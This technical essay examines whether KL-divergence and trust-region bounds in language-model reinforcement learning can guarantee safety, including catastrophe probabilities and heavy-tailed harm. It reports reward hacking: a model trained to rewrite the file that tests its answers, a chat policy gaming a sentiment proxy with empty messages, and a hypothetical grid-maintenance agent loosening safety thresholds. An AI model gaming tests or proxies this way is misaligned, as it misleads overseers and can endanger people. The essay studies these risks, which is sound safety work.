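A trainer has a batch of replies from the current model and wants to know whether an updated model would score higher. The current model serves as the reference here. The exact calculation multiplies each reply's reward by its density ratio, which is the product of the density ratios of all its tokens. This product is very noisy for long replies, as *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, so most algorithms use a sum instead. For two tokens with density ratios 1 + x and 1 + y, the exact change is

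(1 + x)(1 + y) − 1 = x + y + xy

The approximation, called a surrogate, keeps x + y and drops xy. A reply of 4,096 tokens has 8.4 million such products, one for each pair of tokens, plus products of three or more terms. A trust region is a set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogate to be reliable, and trust-region bounds limit the surrogate's error within it.

The classical bound assumes discounting. In the form that Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, quote, the error is at most

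2ξγ/(1 − γ)² × TV²

Here ξ is the most any action can be better or worse than the policy's average, and TV is the largest distance between the two policies' action choices in any situation. With ξ = 1 and TV = 0.01, the error is at most 2 for a discount factor of 0.99 and at most 200 for 0.999. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still presents a bound of this kind as the basis for current methods.

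Few training runs follow the theory strictly. In *Absolute Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) derive related bounds for robot control, with Pinsker's √(KL/2) in place of TV. They report that the theoretical coefficients often lead to very small steps, so they choose a KL limit by hand, as is usual. The resulting algorithm may work well, but it no longer has the guarantee that motivated it.

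For language models the classical formula breaks down altogether. The reward usually arrives only when the reply is complete, so trainers do not discount later tokens, and γ = 1 makes the denominator zero. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, prove that the classical trust region then contains only the current policy, so it permits no update at all. This applies to the classical formula and not to every possible bound. Qi and colleagues derive a replacement for replies of at most T tokens, in which the error is at most

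2ξT(T − 1) × TV²

where ξ is now the largest absolute reward. They also prove a version that adds up the average TV at each token and multiplies the total by 4ξ. Both contain the size of the reward as a factor, for the same reason that the simple cap contains R.

Li, Liu and colleagues calculate such bounds for a reply of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token and a reward between 0 and 1. The classical approach, adapted to a reply of fixed length, caps the surrogate error at 1,677. They lower this cap by adding the KL divergences before converting them to TV, and lower it further by assuming that the divergence over the whole reply is also small. The table compares their caps with R × TV under the same assumptions.

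| Assumptions, each row adding to the one above | Lowest cap on the surrogate error | Cap on the difference in expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.0001 nats at any token | 35 | 0.45 |
| At most 0.01 nats for the whole reply | 8.2 | 0.071 |
| TV at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 for the whole reply | 4.1 | 0.05 |

Li, Liu and colleagues describe their guarantees as non-vacuous, which seems too strong for this example. A cap of 4.1 certifies an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1, but no real gain can exceed 1. Someone making a safety claim, however, only needs to know how much worse the new policy can be, and the right-hand column gives that without the surrogate.

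Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the surrogate error by setting stricter limits on early tokens, because a change to one token affects the context of every later token. Their method also limits the average divergence up to each point in the reply. If that average is capped at half the single-token limit, the bound halves, but the factor T(T − 1) remains, so the cap of 1,677 would fall only to about 839. Their models still scored better on competition mathematics than models trained with uniform limits, so a bound can suggest a useful training method even when it is too loose to guarantee anything.

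### A small average can hide a large divergence

The chain rule averages divergence over contexts, and Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a small average puts no limit on the divergence in any one context. Suppose one context occurs with probability p under the reference, the two models diverge by 1 nat there, and they agree everywhere else. The divergence for the whole reply is then p nats. As p shrinks, this total approaches zero, but the divergence in that context stays at 1 nat.

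The cap on expected loss still holds, but only for the mix of prompts on which the developer measured the divergence. If p is one in a million, the rare context adds little to the average loss on that mix. But if the context is a particular phrase in the prompt, an attacker can type that phrase every time. For the attacker's prompts, the divergence is 1 nat instead of 0.000001, and the cap rises from 0.0007 × R to 0.71 × R. A guarantee against deliberate misuse therefore needs a limit on the divergence for every prompt, which the developer cannot establish by sampling ordinary prompts.

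Common training safeguards don't set such a limit. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, stops rewarding further change once a sampled token's density ratio leaves a set interval, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues show that this rule tracks TV poorly. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, so the rule isn't triggered even though 0.19 of probability has moved. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves less than 0.01 of probability but triggers the rule, because the ratio is 100.

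They conclude that training should limit TV instead, and their models learn faster and more stably that way. For safety, though, the rare token may be the more worrying of the two. If it begins a catastrophe with R = 1000, raising its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers expected utility by nearly 10 units.

Li, Liu and colleagues' method discards from the training data any reply in which the divergence at some token is too large, but this does not change how far apart the two models already are. The limits that kept training stable in their experiments were also much looser than those in their worked example. One run allowed an average of 0.001 nats per token, which over 4,096 tokens would total 4.1 nats and give a cap of 0.99 × R.

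### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent training recipes do not try to keep the model close to its reference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work from 2025 that recommends dropping the KL penalty because it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a penalty weight of only 0.001 for tasks with checkable answers and no penalty in its main results for other tasks.

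Moya and colleagues' limit is 6 nats for a weight of 0.1 but 600 nats for a weight of 0.001, so a weight that small guarantees almost nothing. A weight of 30 would lower the limit to 0.02 nats, which would cap the loss at a tenth of the range.

The real divergence may be far below 600 nats. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that, as the penalty weight approaches zero, the ideal solution approaches the reference restricted to its correct answers. If the reference is right 40 per cent of the time, every correct answer becomes 2.5 times as likely, and the divergence is ln(2.5), or 0.92 nats. A model that always gave the same correct answer would get the same training score, but if the reference gave that answer with probability e⁻⁵⁰, the divergence would be 50 nats. The developer therefore can't infer the divergence from the training score and has to measure it.

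Experimental evidence about the penalty's effect is also mixed. *APO* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, found that removing the penalty increased the model's divergence from the reference. The model learned faster and did better at most stages on a test of mathematical reasoning, but it did worse on general benchmarks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on models that had learned to exploit an automatic judge. The exploitation, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight.

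Even a recipe with a penalty may measure distance from the wrong model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for stability but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. The reported divergence drops to zero at each replacement, but the distance from the original model remains. Trust-region methods have a similar problem because they compare each policy only with the previous one. Over a thousand updates with a TV of 0.01 each, the bound on total TV could reach 10, which is vacuous because TV cannot exceed 1. Supporting a safety claim about the original reference requires the probabilities it gives to the final model's replies.

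Those probabilities should also come from the software that will serve users. Li, Liu and colleagues report that training and generation software can give different probabilities for identical model parameters, because they round and combine numbers differently. In models that send each token through only some of their components, a tiny rounding difference can change which components the token goes through, and a token's probability can change from 0.9 to 0.001. A divergence measured in the training software may therefore be for a slightly different policy from the one people use.

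## What the guarantee still says when a rare outcome is catastrophic but bounded

A KL budget limits the probability of every event, including the catastrophe. In the catastrophe example, this limit gives a much lower cap on lost utility than Pinsker's inequality does, because Pinsker's multiplies the whole utility range by a distance that doesn't depend on how rare the catastrophe is under the reference. At 0.01 nats, the cap is 1.6 units, compared with 71 from Pinsker's.

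### From a KL budget to a probability

Sort all outcomes into two groups, the catastrophe and everything else, and let p be the policy's probability of the catastrophe and q the reference's. By the data processing inequality, sorting outcomes into groups cannot raise the KL divergence, so

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this inequality to calculate how far a model must move from its reference to reach a given success rate on a mathematics problem. For a safety claim, we instead fix the budget and solve for the largest p it allows. The left-hand side is zero when p = q and rises as p grows, so there is a single solution, which a few lines of code can find. For example, with q at one in a million and p = 0.0119, the first term is 0.112 and the second is −0.012, which add up to 0.1. A budget of 0.1 nats therefore allows a catastrophe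 at most 1.2 per cent of the time.

This caps the loss at 999 times the rise in the probability of the catastrophe, plus what the policy could lose on ordinary outcomes. Ordinary outcomes have utilities between 0 and 1, so Pinsker's inequality limits the second term to √(KL/2). That term also can't exceed the reference's average of 0.7.

| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible probability of catastrophe | Cap on loss from the two-outcome formula | Cap on loss from Pinsker's inequality |
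|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.6 | 70.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12 | 224 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 96 | 707 |
| 10 | 76% | 763 | 2,236 (vacuous) |

The probabilities in the second column are exact limits. A policy that takes the extra probability proportionally from all other outcomes reaches them, so no tighter limits can be derived from q and the KL divergence alone.

The improvement is largest for small budgets, but the possible loss is still large even there. At 0.01 nats, the policy may reach the catastrophe about 1,600 times as often as the reference, and the loss is capped at 1.6 units, which is more than the difference between a perfect ordinary result and a worthless one. A developer who will accept a loss of 0.1 units can now allow about 0.0003 nats, roughly 15,000 times the budget allowed by Pinsker's inequality. A model that solves 40 per cent of its tasks could then improve to about 41.2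 per cent, instead of 40.01 per cent.

The direction of the divergence matters for these caps, although it did not for Pinsker's inequality. If the budget applies to KL(Q‖P), p and q swap places in the formula, and the policy can reach the catastrophe up to 1 per cent of the time at 0.01 nats and up to 63 per cent of the time at 1 nat. Trust Region Policy Optimization, a training algorithm, limits the divergence in that direction. The caps in the table require a budget on KL(P‖Q).

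### A safer reference lowers the cap only slowly

The cap depends only logarithmically on q, the reference's probability of catastrophe. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that under a fixed KL(P‖Q) budget, the highest probability a policy can give to a rare action shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(1/q). The limits for a budget of 0.1 nats are as follows.

| Reference's probability of catastrophe | Policy's highest possible probability |
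|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% |
| One in a million | 1.2% |
| One in a billion | 0.68% |
| One in a trillion | 0.47% |
| Zero | 0 |

Making the reference a billion times safer, from the first row to the fourth, lowers the cap by a factor of eight. Under a limit on the density ratio itself, the same change would lower the cap by a factor of a billion. One advantage of the logarithm is that a large error in the developer's estimate of q has a much smaller effect on the cap. If the true figure is one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the cap is about three times higher. But if the probability of catastrophe must stay near one in a million, no realistic improvement in the reference makes 0.1 nats an acceptable budget.

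### Where a limit on TV would let the probability go

A TV limit of 0.01 allows a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, no matter how safe the reference is. Cohen and colleagues support their preference for KL with a theorem that shows why training might use the whole allowance. Among policies within the limit, the one that scores highest on the proxy gives more probability than the reference does only to actions that are optimal for the proxy.

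To prove this, suppose the policy had raised the probability of some action that is not optimal. Moving a small amount of probability from that action to an optimal one would increase the proxy score. It would not increase TV, because removing the probability brings the policy closer to the reference by that amount, and adding it elsewhere moves the policy further away by at most the same amount. The original policy therefore cannot have been the highest-scoring one.

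If the proxy wrongly scores the catastrophe above everything else, all the added probability goes to the catastrophe. With a KL budget, the increase is spread more widely, because raising the probability of a rare outcome further uses more of the budget than raising that of a common one by the same amount.

### An imitation gives some probability to what people never do

When the reference is an imitation of careful people, q may be zero for the people themselves, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it cannot be zero for an ideal imitator. They study Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length.

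For any program that predicts a careful person well, there is a longer one that makes identical predictions until some particular event first happens, and from then on pursues the proxy as effectively as it can. Because the event is new, both programs fit the past data equally well, so that data can't change their relative weight. If the second program is k bits longer, its weight is 2^(−k) times that of the first. The same construction works for every program in the mixture, so when the event occurs, the imitator gives a probability of at least about 2^(−k) to a complete switch to pursuing the proxy. A policy that makes this switch adds at most k × ln 2, or about 0.69k nats, to its divergence, and adds it only once, however long it then acts.

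More demonstrations hardly help. They matter only because simple events occur during them, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can also copy the reference until such an event occurs, which leaves its whole divergence budget available at that point.

The theorem is weaker at small budgets than this may suggest. The k extra bits have to describe the event, the objective, a search procedure and Bayes' rule, which would probably take hundreds of bits in any ordinary programming language. A budget of 10 nats covers only about 14 bits. The proof therefore shows that budgets of perhaps hundreds of nats fail for an idealised predictor that nobody can run. Experiments are needed to determine whether 10 or 20 nats is too many for a real language model.

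### The Mixtral experiment and a later test

Cohen and colleagues tried this in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, as the reference. The policy in training played a teacher in a chat, and Mixtral played the student. The proxy reward was a small classifier's score for how positive each student reply was. They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, but it either had no effect on the policy or kept it from learning anything, so they built a hard KL budget for the whole chat into the policy.

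With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point, and a chat of fixed length has room for many of them. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which the reference itself predicted silence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour but less reliably.

Ten nats corresponds to a frequency of one in 22,000. The authors doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind, so the policy was probably more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral learned from, although it was within 10 nats of Mixtral. They then asked another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of chats.

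| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 20-nat policy | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| Reference against 10-nat policy | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the chat while keeping the total budget fixed halved the average divergence per token but did not make the teacher more normal. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, which is good evidence that developers should track the total divergence.

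This was a small study, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the authors discarded because it earned too little reward. A rude teacher is also far from catastrophic. The result does not contradict any bound, since 10 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76 per cent. It shows that ordinary training can lead from a sensible reference to strange behaviour within a budget that large.

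Later evidence from more recent methods is even less favourable, although it concerns penalties rather than budgets. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or pass by rewriting the file that tested its answer. The reference model had learned from demonstrations, 10 per cent of which cheated in this way. After training with each of three KL penalty weights (0, 0.001 and 0.01), the model cheated more than 96 per cent of the time.

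They suggest that cheating replies reuse many of the reference's tokens and local patterns, which keeps the divergence low. The two-outcome formula also suggests that the divergence can be low. If the reference cheated 10 per cent of the time, as its demonstrations do, raising the rate to 96 per cent would take only about 2 nats for the whole reply. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty could be as little as 0.02 points of reward, while a passing answer earns a full point. A hard limit of 0.1 nats would have held the cheating to 26 per cent. The same team reduced it to 1 per cent by training a second model to tell the policy's answers from the demonstrations and making the reward depend on passing as a demonstration.

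### References that rule things out

The caps drop to zero if the reference gives the catastrophe no probability, and Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator designed to do this. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the person that remains plausible. With the probability left over, it asks a human for help. As long as the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person, and the policy can't do anything the person never does. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

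In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar guarantee without a KL budget. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. The agent expects less value in new situations because it thinks they might lead to that reward, and a trusted mentor takes over when the expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is large enough, the agent never causes a catastrophe of a given kind before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the catastrophe, so the guarantee covers only catastrophes with short descriptions. This agent is uncomputable as well, and the paper reports no experiments.

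### A large cap is not evidence of a large loss

Someone who trusts KL penalties could accept these numbers but object that the caps describe the worst policy within a KL budget, which is not the policy a developer deploys. A model can diverge from the reference policy by 10 nats just by changing its tone, without becoming more likely to cause a catastrophe. A cap of 763 units therefore doesn't imply that a loss of 763 units, or even one unit, is likely.

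This is correct, and there is some empirical evidence for it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most reward hacking in earlier research was benign. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with a KL penalty than without one, so penalties can help even when they guarantee very little.

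The objection also suggests a way to get a lower cap. Divergence that a policy has used for harmless changes cannot also be used for harmful ones. Suppose a developer measures a total of 0.1 nats and finds that the success rate has risen from 50 to 70 per cent. That rise alone accounts for at least 0.082 nats by the two-outcome formula. The chain rule leaves at most 0.018 nats for everything else, so the highest possible probability of catastrophe falls from 1.2 per cent to less than 0.3 per cent. This holds whether the developer's test would count a catastrophe as a success or as a failure.

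If the cap on the loss is large, the divergence bound does not rule out a large loss, so a developer who believes the loss is small needs another reason. The usual reason is that training does not tend to push the model toward the catastrophe, but whether that is true depends on the proxy.

### Whether the proxy favours the catastrophe

The policy with the highest average proxy score within a KL budget multiplies the reference's probability of each outcome by exp(proxy score/β), for some positive β that depends on the budget, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, notes that the change in the odds between any two outcomes therefore depends only on the gap between their proxy scores.

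We can apply this to a simplified version of the catastrophe example. Suppose the reference has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and otherwise produces good and poor results equally often. The proxy scores good results 0.9 and poor ones 0. The table shows how often the highest-scoring policy reaches the catastrophe, depending on how the proxy scores the catastrophe.

| Proxy score of the catastrophe | Budget of 0.01 nats | Budget of 0.1 nats | Budget of 1 nat |
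|---|---|---|---|
| 0, like a poor result | 0.9 in a million | 0.6 in a million | 0 |
| 0.9, like a good result | 1.1 in a million | 1.4 in a million | Anything up to 3.5% |
| 1, slightly above a good result | 1.2 in a million | 1.6 in a million | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

The optimist is right about most of this table. If the proxy scores the catastrophe as bad, optimisation makes it rarer. If the proxy scores it slightly above a good result, a small budget goes almost entirely on turning poor results into good ones, and the catastrophe's probability stays thousands of times below its cap. But a policy that always produces good results has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so with a budget of 1 nat the policy can go past that point, and it can then score higher only by producing more catastrophes. If the proxy scores a catastrophe exactly like a good result, replacing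 one with the other doesn't change the score, so nothing prevents it, and every policy in that cell scores the same. In the last row, the proxy overrates the catastrophe enormously, and training pushes the policy towards the worst case.

Marklund and colleagues describe how an innocent-looking proxy could end up in one of the lower rows. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens these thresholds, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. They also prove that a sufficiently capable agent will fall below a set safety threshold if it optimises any fixed proxy that contains too little information about what its designer wants. The main theorem makes the strong assumption that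 the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They further prove that optimisation does better than a safe baseline if the proxy is suitable and the pull towards that baseline is strong enough. These results support limiting divergence, but they do not identify a safe budget for a particular system.

Real training also departs from the formula behind the table. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication problems without a KL penalty. For each problem, their checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Since both earned the same reward, the formula predicts that the wrong answers' share of accepted answers would stay at its initial 13 per cent or so. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, the share fell to 2.5 per cent. When it accepted the same wrong answer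 for every problem, the share ended at 16 per cent on average, a change within the margin of error.

This happens because all the problems share the model's parameters. Training on a problem where the checker accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more likely on the other problems too, and training on one where the checker rejects it makes it less likely. The size of each training step also mattered. With steps three times as large, the share of the wrong answer accepted on every problem rose by 60 percentage points, and it rose in all ten runs. The checker and the starting model were the same, so a developer who had inspected only those could not have predicted which result would occur.

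## What is lost when harm has no upper limit

Harm here means the negative of utility, so a policy's loss is its expected harm minus the reference policy's. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, the utility range R is infinite and the cap R × TV places no limit on the loss. A KL budget can still cap the loss, but only if very large harms are rare enough under the reference policy.

### A tiny probability of an enormous harm

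Suppose a policy copies the reference except that, with probability δ, it causes an outcome with utility −M/δ. Its TV from the reference is at most δ, and its loss is

δ × (E_Q[u] + M/δ) = M + δ × E_Q[u]

The policy mixes a little of another distribution into the reference, which statisticians call contamination. If M is 100, the reference averages 0.7 and δ is one in a million, the added outcome is worth −M/δ, or −100 million, and the loss is just over 100. M can be any number, so limiting TV to any value above zero does not cap the loss.

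A single contaminated policy can have an infinite average loss. Suppose that whenever it departs from the reference, it causes a harm of 2 with probability 1/2, a harm of 4 with probability 1/4, a harm of 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average harm per departure, so the policy's average loss is infinite even if it departs from the reference only once in a billion times. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves an exact worst-case formula for TV that holds for any loss whose average under the reference is finite, and the formula also gives an infinite loss here.

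A budget on KL(Q‖P), the direction that averages under the reference, fails in the same way. The contaminated policy gives every outcome at least 1 − δ times its reference probability, so Q/P never exceeds 1/(1 − δ). The divergence is therefore at most −ln(1 − δ), about 0.01 nats for δ = 0.01, however large the harm. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives a cap that uses this direction, but the cap requires the new policy's extreme outcomes to be about as rare as a Gaussian's, which a developer can't assume about a policy whose safety is in question.

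A limit on KL(P‖Q) is harder to evade, because giving an outcome a particular probability under P uses up more of the allowed divergence the rarer that outcome is under the reference Q. Whether the limit keeps expected harm bounded depends on how quickly the probability of harm under Q falls as the harm gets larger.

### Why a KL budget fails for heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under the reference, a policy can raise that quantity's average by any amount while keeping its own KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. They focus mainly on reward, but the proof applies equally to harm.

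Let S(t) be the reference's probability of a harm greater than t. Harm is heavy-tailed if S(t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a. Given a number c and some t larger than c, the new policy raises the probability of a harm above t from S(t) to c/t. It multiplies the probabilities of all harms above t by the same factor and scales down all other probabilities so that the total is still 1.

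To see what this does to expected harm, measure harm from the reference's average, so that the average is zero. Harms above t then average more than t, and the remaining harms average less than zero. The policy has moved a probability of c/t − S(t) from the lower group to the upper one, so expected harm rises by at least

(c/t − S(t)) × t = c − t × S(t)

If the reference's expected harm is finite, t × S(t) shrinks to zero as t grows, and the rise is at least about c.

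The KL divergence is easy to calculate because the density ratio has only two values, one above t and one below:

KL(P‖Q) = (1 − c/t) × ln((1 − c/t)/(1 − S(t))) + (c/t) × ln((c/t)/S(t))

The first term goes to zero as t grows. Since c/t is less than 1, the second term is at most (c/t) × ln(1/S(t)). For a heavy-tailed harm, S(t) exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough, so ln(1/S(t)) is less than at and the second term is less than a × c. This holds for every positive a, so the second term also goes to zero, and so does the divergence. The extra expected harm stays near or above c, which was chosen arbitrarily.

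Raising expected harm by c through events of size t takes an added probability of about c/t. Each unit of that probability adds about ln(1/S(t)) nats to the divergence, so the total is about (c/t) ln(1/S(t)). If ln(1/S(t)) grows more slowly than t, this total falls as the events get larger and rarer.

### A power-law example

Suppose the reference causes a harm greater than t with probability t⁻³, for every t from 1 upwards. Its average harm is 1.5, and harms above any level t average 1.5 × t. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of a harm above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The KL divergence is

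0.99 × ln(0.99) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000000001) = −0.010 + 0.161 = 0.151 nats

and expected harm rises by about 0.01 × 1,500 = 15. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.0003 nats, but expected harm still rises by about 15. This second policy causes a harm above a million once in 100,000 times, so ten thousand test runs would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

The next table gives the divergence that the same change produces from three references. Harm follows a power law under the first, exceeds t with probability e^(−t) under the second, and has a standard Gaussian distribution under the third. Expected harm rises by about 15 under the power law and by about 10 under the other two.

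| Harm level t | KL cost, power law | KL cost, exponential | KL cost, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats | 5 million nats |

When the reference distribution is Gaussian, raising the average harm by a given amount takes more divergence if the policy does it through larger harms. For the same divergence, the policy can raise the average more by making many moderate harms slightly more likely. The exponential reference is the borderline case, where the divergence required levels off as the harms get larger.

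In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) had already shown a stronger result for financial and other losses. If the reference is a power law, a lognormal or another common distribution with a heavier tail than an exponential, every KL budget above zero allows distributions with an infinite average. For example, a distribution in which harm exceeds t with probability 1/t has an infinite average, but its KL divergence from our power-law reference is only 0.90 nats. Mixing 1 per cent of that distribution into the reference still gives an infinite average, and because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence from the reference is at most 1 per cent of 0.90, or 0.009 nats. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) extends the finding to other divergences that grow at a similar rate.

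### The limit on probability remains

With a KL budget, the two-outcome formula still limits the probability of a harm above any given level, but these limits no longer imply a limit on the average harm. The following probability limits apply to the power-law reference with a budget of 0.1 nats.

| Harm level t | Reference's probability of more | Policy's highest possible probability of more | Rise in expected harm at that limit |
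|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 0.68% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.29% | 4,300 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.18% | 2.7 million |

*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) derives the general pattern. Around a power-law reference, the highest possible probability of a harm above t falls only in proportion to 1/ln(t), so the product of t and that probability grows without limit. A developer could still truthfully claim that a harm above 1,000 has a probability of at most 0.68 per cent, but this doesn't cap expected utility.

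In practice, harm may always be finite. A language model with a limited context can write only finitely many replies, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a distribution over a finite set cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The example supports this approach. If we cut off the power law at a harm of one billion, the range and every cap become finite. But a policy can still add about 15 to expected harm with a divergence of only 0.000004 nats, by making harms above 100 million more likely. No developer could train a useful model under a divergence limit small enough to prevent this.

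### Light tails give a finite cap without a finite range

For light-tailed harm, we can write down the worst policy within a KL budget. Multiply the reference's probability of each outcome by exp(λ × harm) for some positive λ, then divide by Z, the average of exp(λ × harm) under the reference, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula for the highest-scoring policy in the catastrophe example, with harm in place of the proxy score. Call the result P_λ. For any policy P,

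KL(P‖P_λ) = KL(P‖Q) − λ × E_P[harm] + ln Z

The left-hand side cannot be negative, so

E_P[harm] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln Z)/λ

with equality when P is P_λ itself. No policy with the same KL divergence or less can therefore have a higher expected harm than P_λ.

If harm under the reference is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then ln Z = λμ + λ²σ²/2. Substituting this and subtracting μ gives a loss of at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. The best choice of λ is √(2 × KL)/σ, which gives

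loss ≤ σ × √(2 × KL)

The worst policy produces the same bell curve as the reference, shifted towards greater harm by exactly this amount. With σ = 1, a budget of 0.01 nats caps the loss at 0.14, and a budget of 10 nats caps it at 4.5. The cap scales with σ instead of R, so it is finite even though harm has no upper limit here.

Mroueh proves the same cap for every sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning one whose ln Z never exceeds the Gaussian formula. A utility with a finite range R is always sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2, so its cap is R × √(KL/2), the same as from Pinsker's inequality. For somewhat heavier tails, such as those of the exponential distribution, Mroueh's cap has a second term proportional to the KL divergence. If harm is exponential with an average of 1 and the KL divergence is at most 0.1 nats, the cap is 0.55 and the worst policy loses 0.52.

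The parameter σ equals the standard deviation of harm only in special cases such as the Gaussian, so the standard deviation measured in a test is not a safe estimate of it. In the catastrophe example, the standard deviation of utility under the reference is about 1. Using that as σ would give a cap of 0.14 at 0.01 nats, but a policy can lose about 1.6, by the two-outcome formula. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition in that example is about 190, which gives a cap of 27. This is lower than Pinsker's 71 but much higher than the exact limit.

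A light-tailed reference also doesn't guarantee a light-tailed policy. Kruse and colleagues show that a KL budget around a Gaussian reference still allows power-law tails if their variance is finite. A policy could mix a little of the t⁻³ distribution into a Gaussian reference and stay within a small budget, and its expected harm would stay under the cap. But if the developer then uses that policy as the reference for another round of training, the new reference is heavy-tailed, and a KL budget around it no longer caps expected harm. This is a concern for recipes such as *Scaling Up RL* that replace the reference during training.

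### A runaway proxy score is different from a runaway loss

*Catastrophic Goodhart* is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They show that if utility is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can rise without limit as the KL divergence goes to zero, while expected utility ends up no higher than the reference's. The optimisation then achieves nothing, but it doesn't cause a disaster, because when utility is light-tailed, a small divergence still guarantees that expected utility stays close to the reference's.

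Loss can be unlimited only if harm itself has a heavy tail and, as with the bounded catastrophe, the proxy rewards behavior that causes the harm. Suppose a trading agent's score counts borrowed money as profit. A larger loan then raises the score, and also increases the loss if the trade fails. A policy that occasionally takes out an enormous loan would have a very high average score and very high expected harm, while adding almost no KL divergence.

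A heavy-tailed proxy also makes it hard to predict what training will do. The formula for the highest-scoring policy requires the average of exp(proxy score/β) under the reference to be finite. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states this condition explicitly. If high scores are heavy-tailed, the average is infinite for every β, and no highest-scoring policy exists because making the exploit rarer and more extreme always raises the score. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence would probably grow together, which might leave room for real improvement. Under a hard KL budget, they think utility would probably end up near the reference's level. They argue that once the reward is very large, making an exploit more severe raises it more than improving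 the quality of ordinary replies does. They did not test these predictions by training a model.

Light tails do not make the proxy reliable either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then utility can rise without limit as the penalty weakens. They also give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, but selecting for a high proxy score brings no improvement in the end. Only outcomes of middling utility have any error, so the highest scores come mostly from large positive errors on those outcomes. They suggest that this kind of dependence between error and utility explains why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true reward eventually fell, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appear to be light-tailed.

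### A policy controls replies, and only indirectly their consequences

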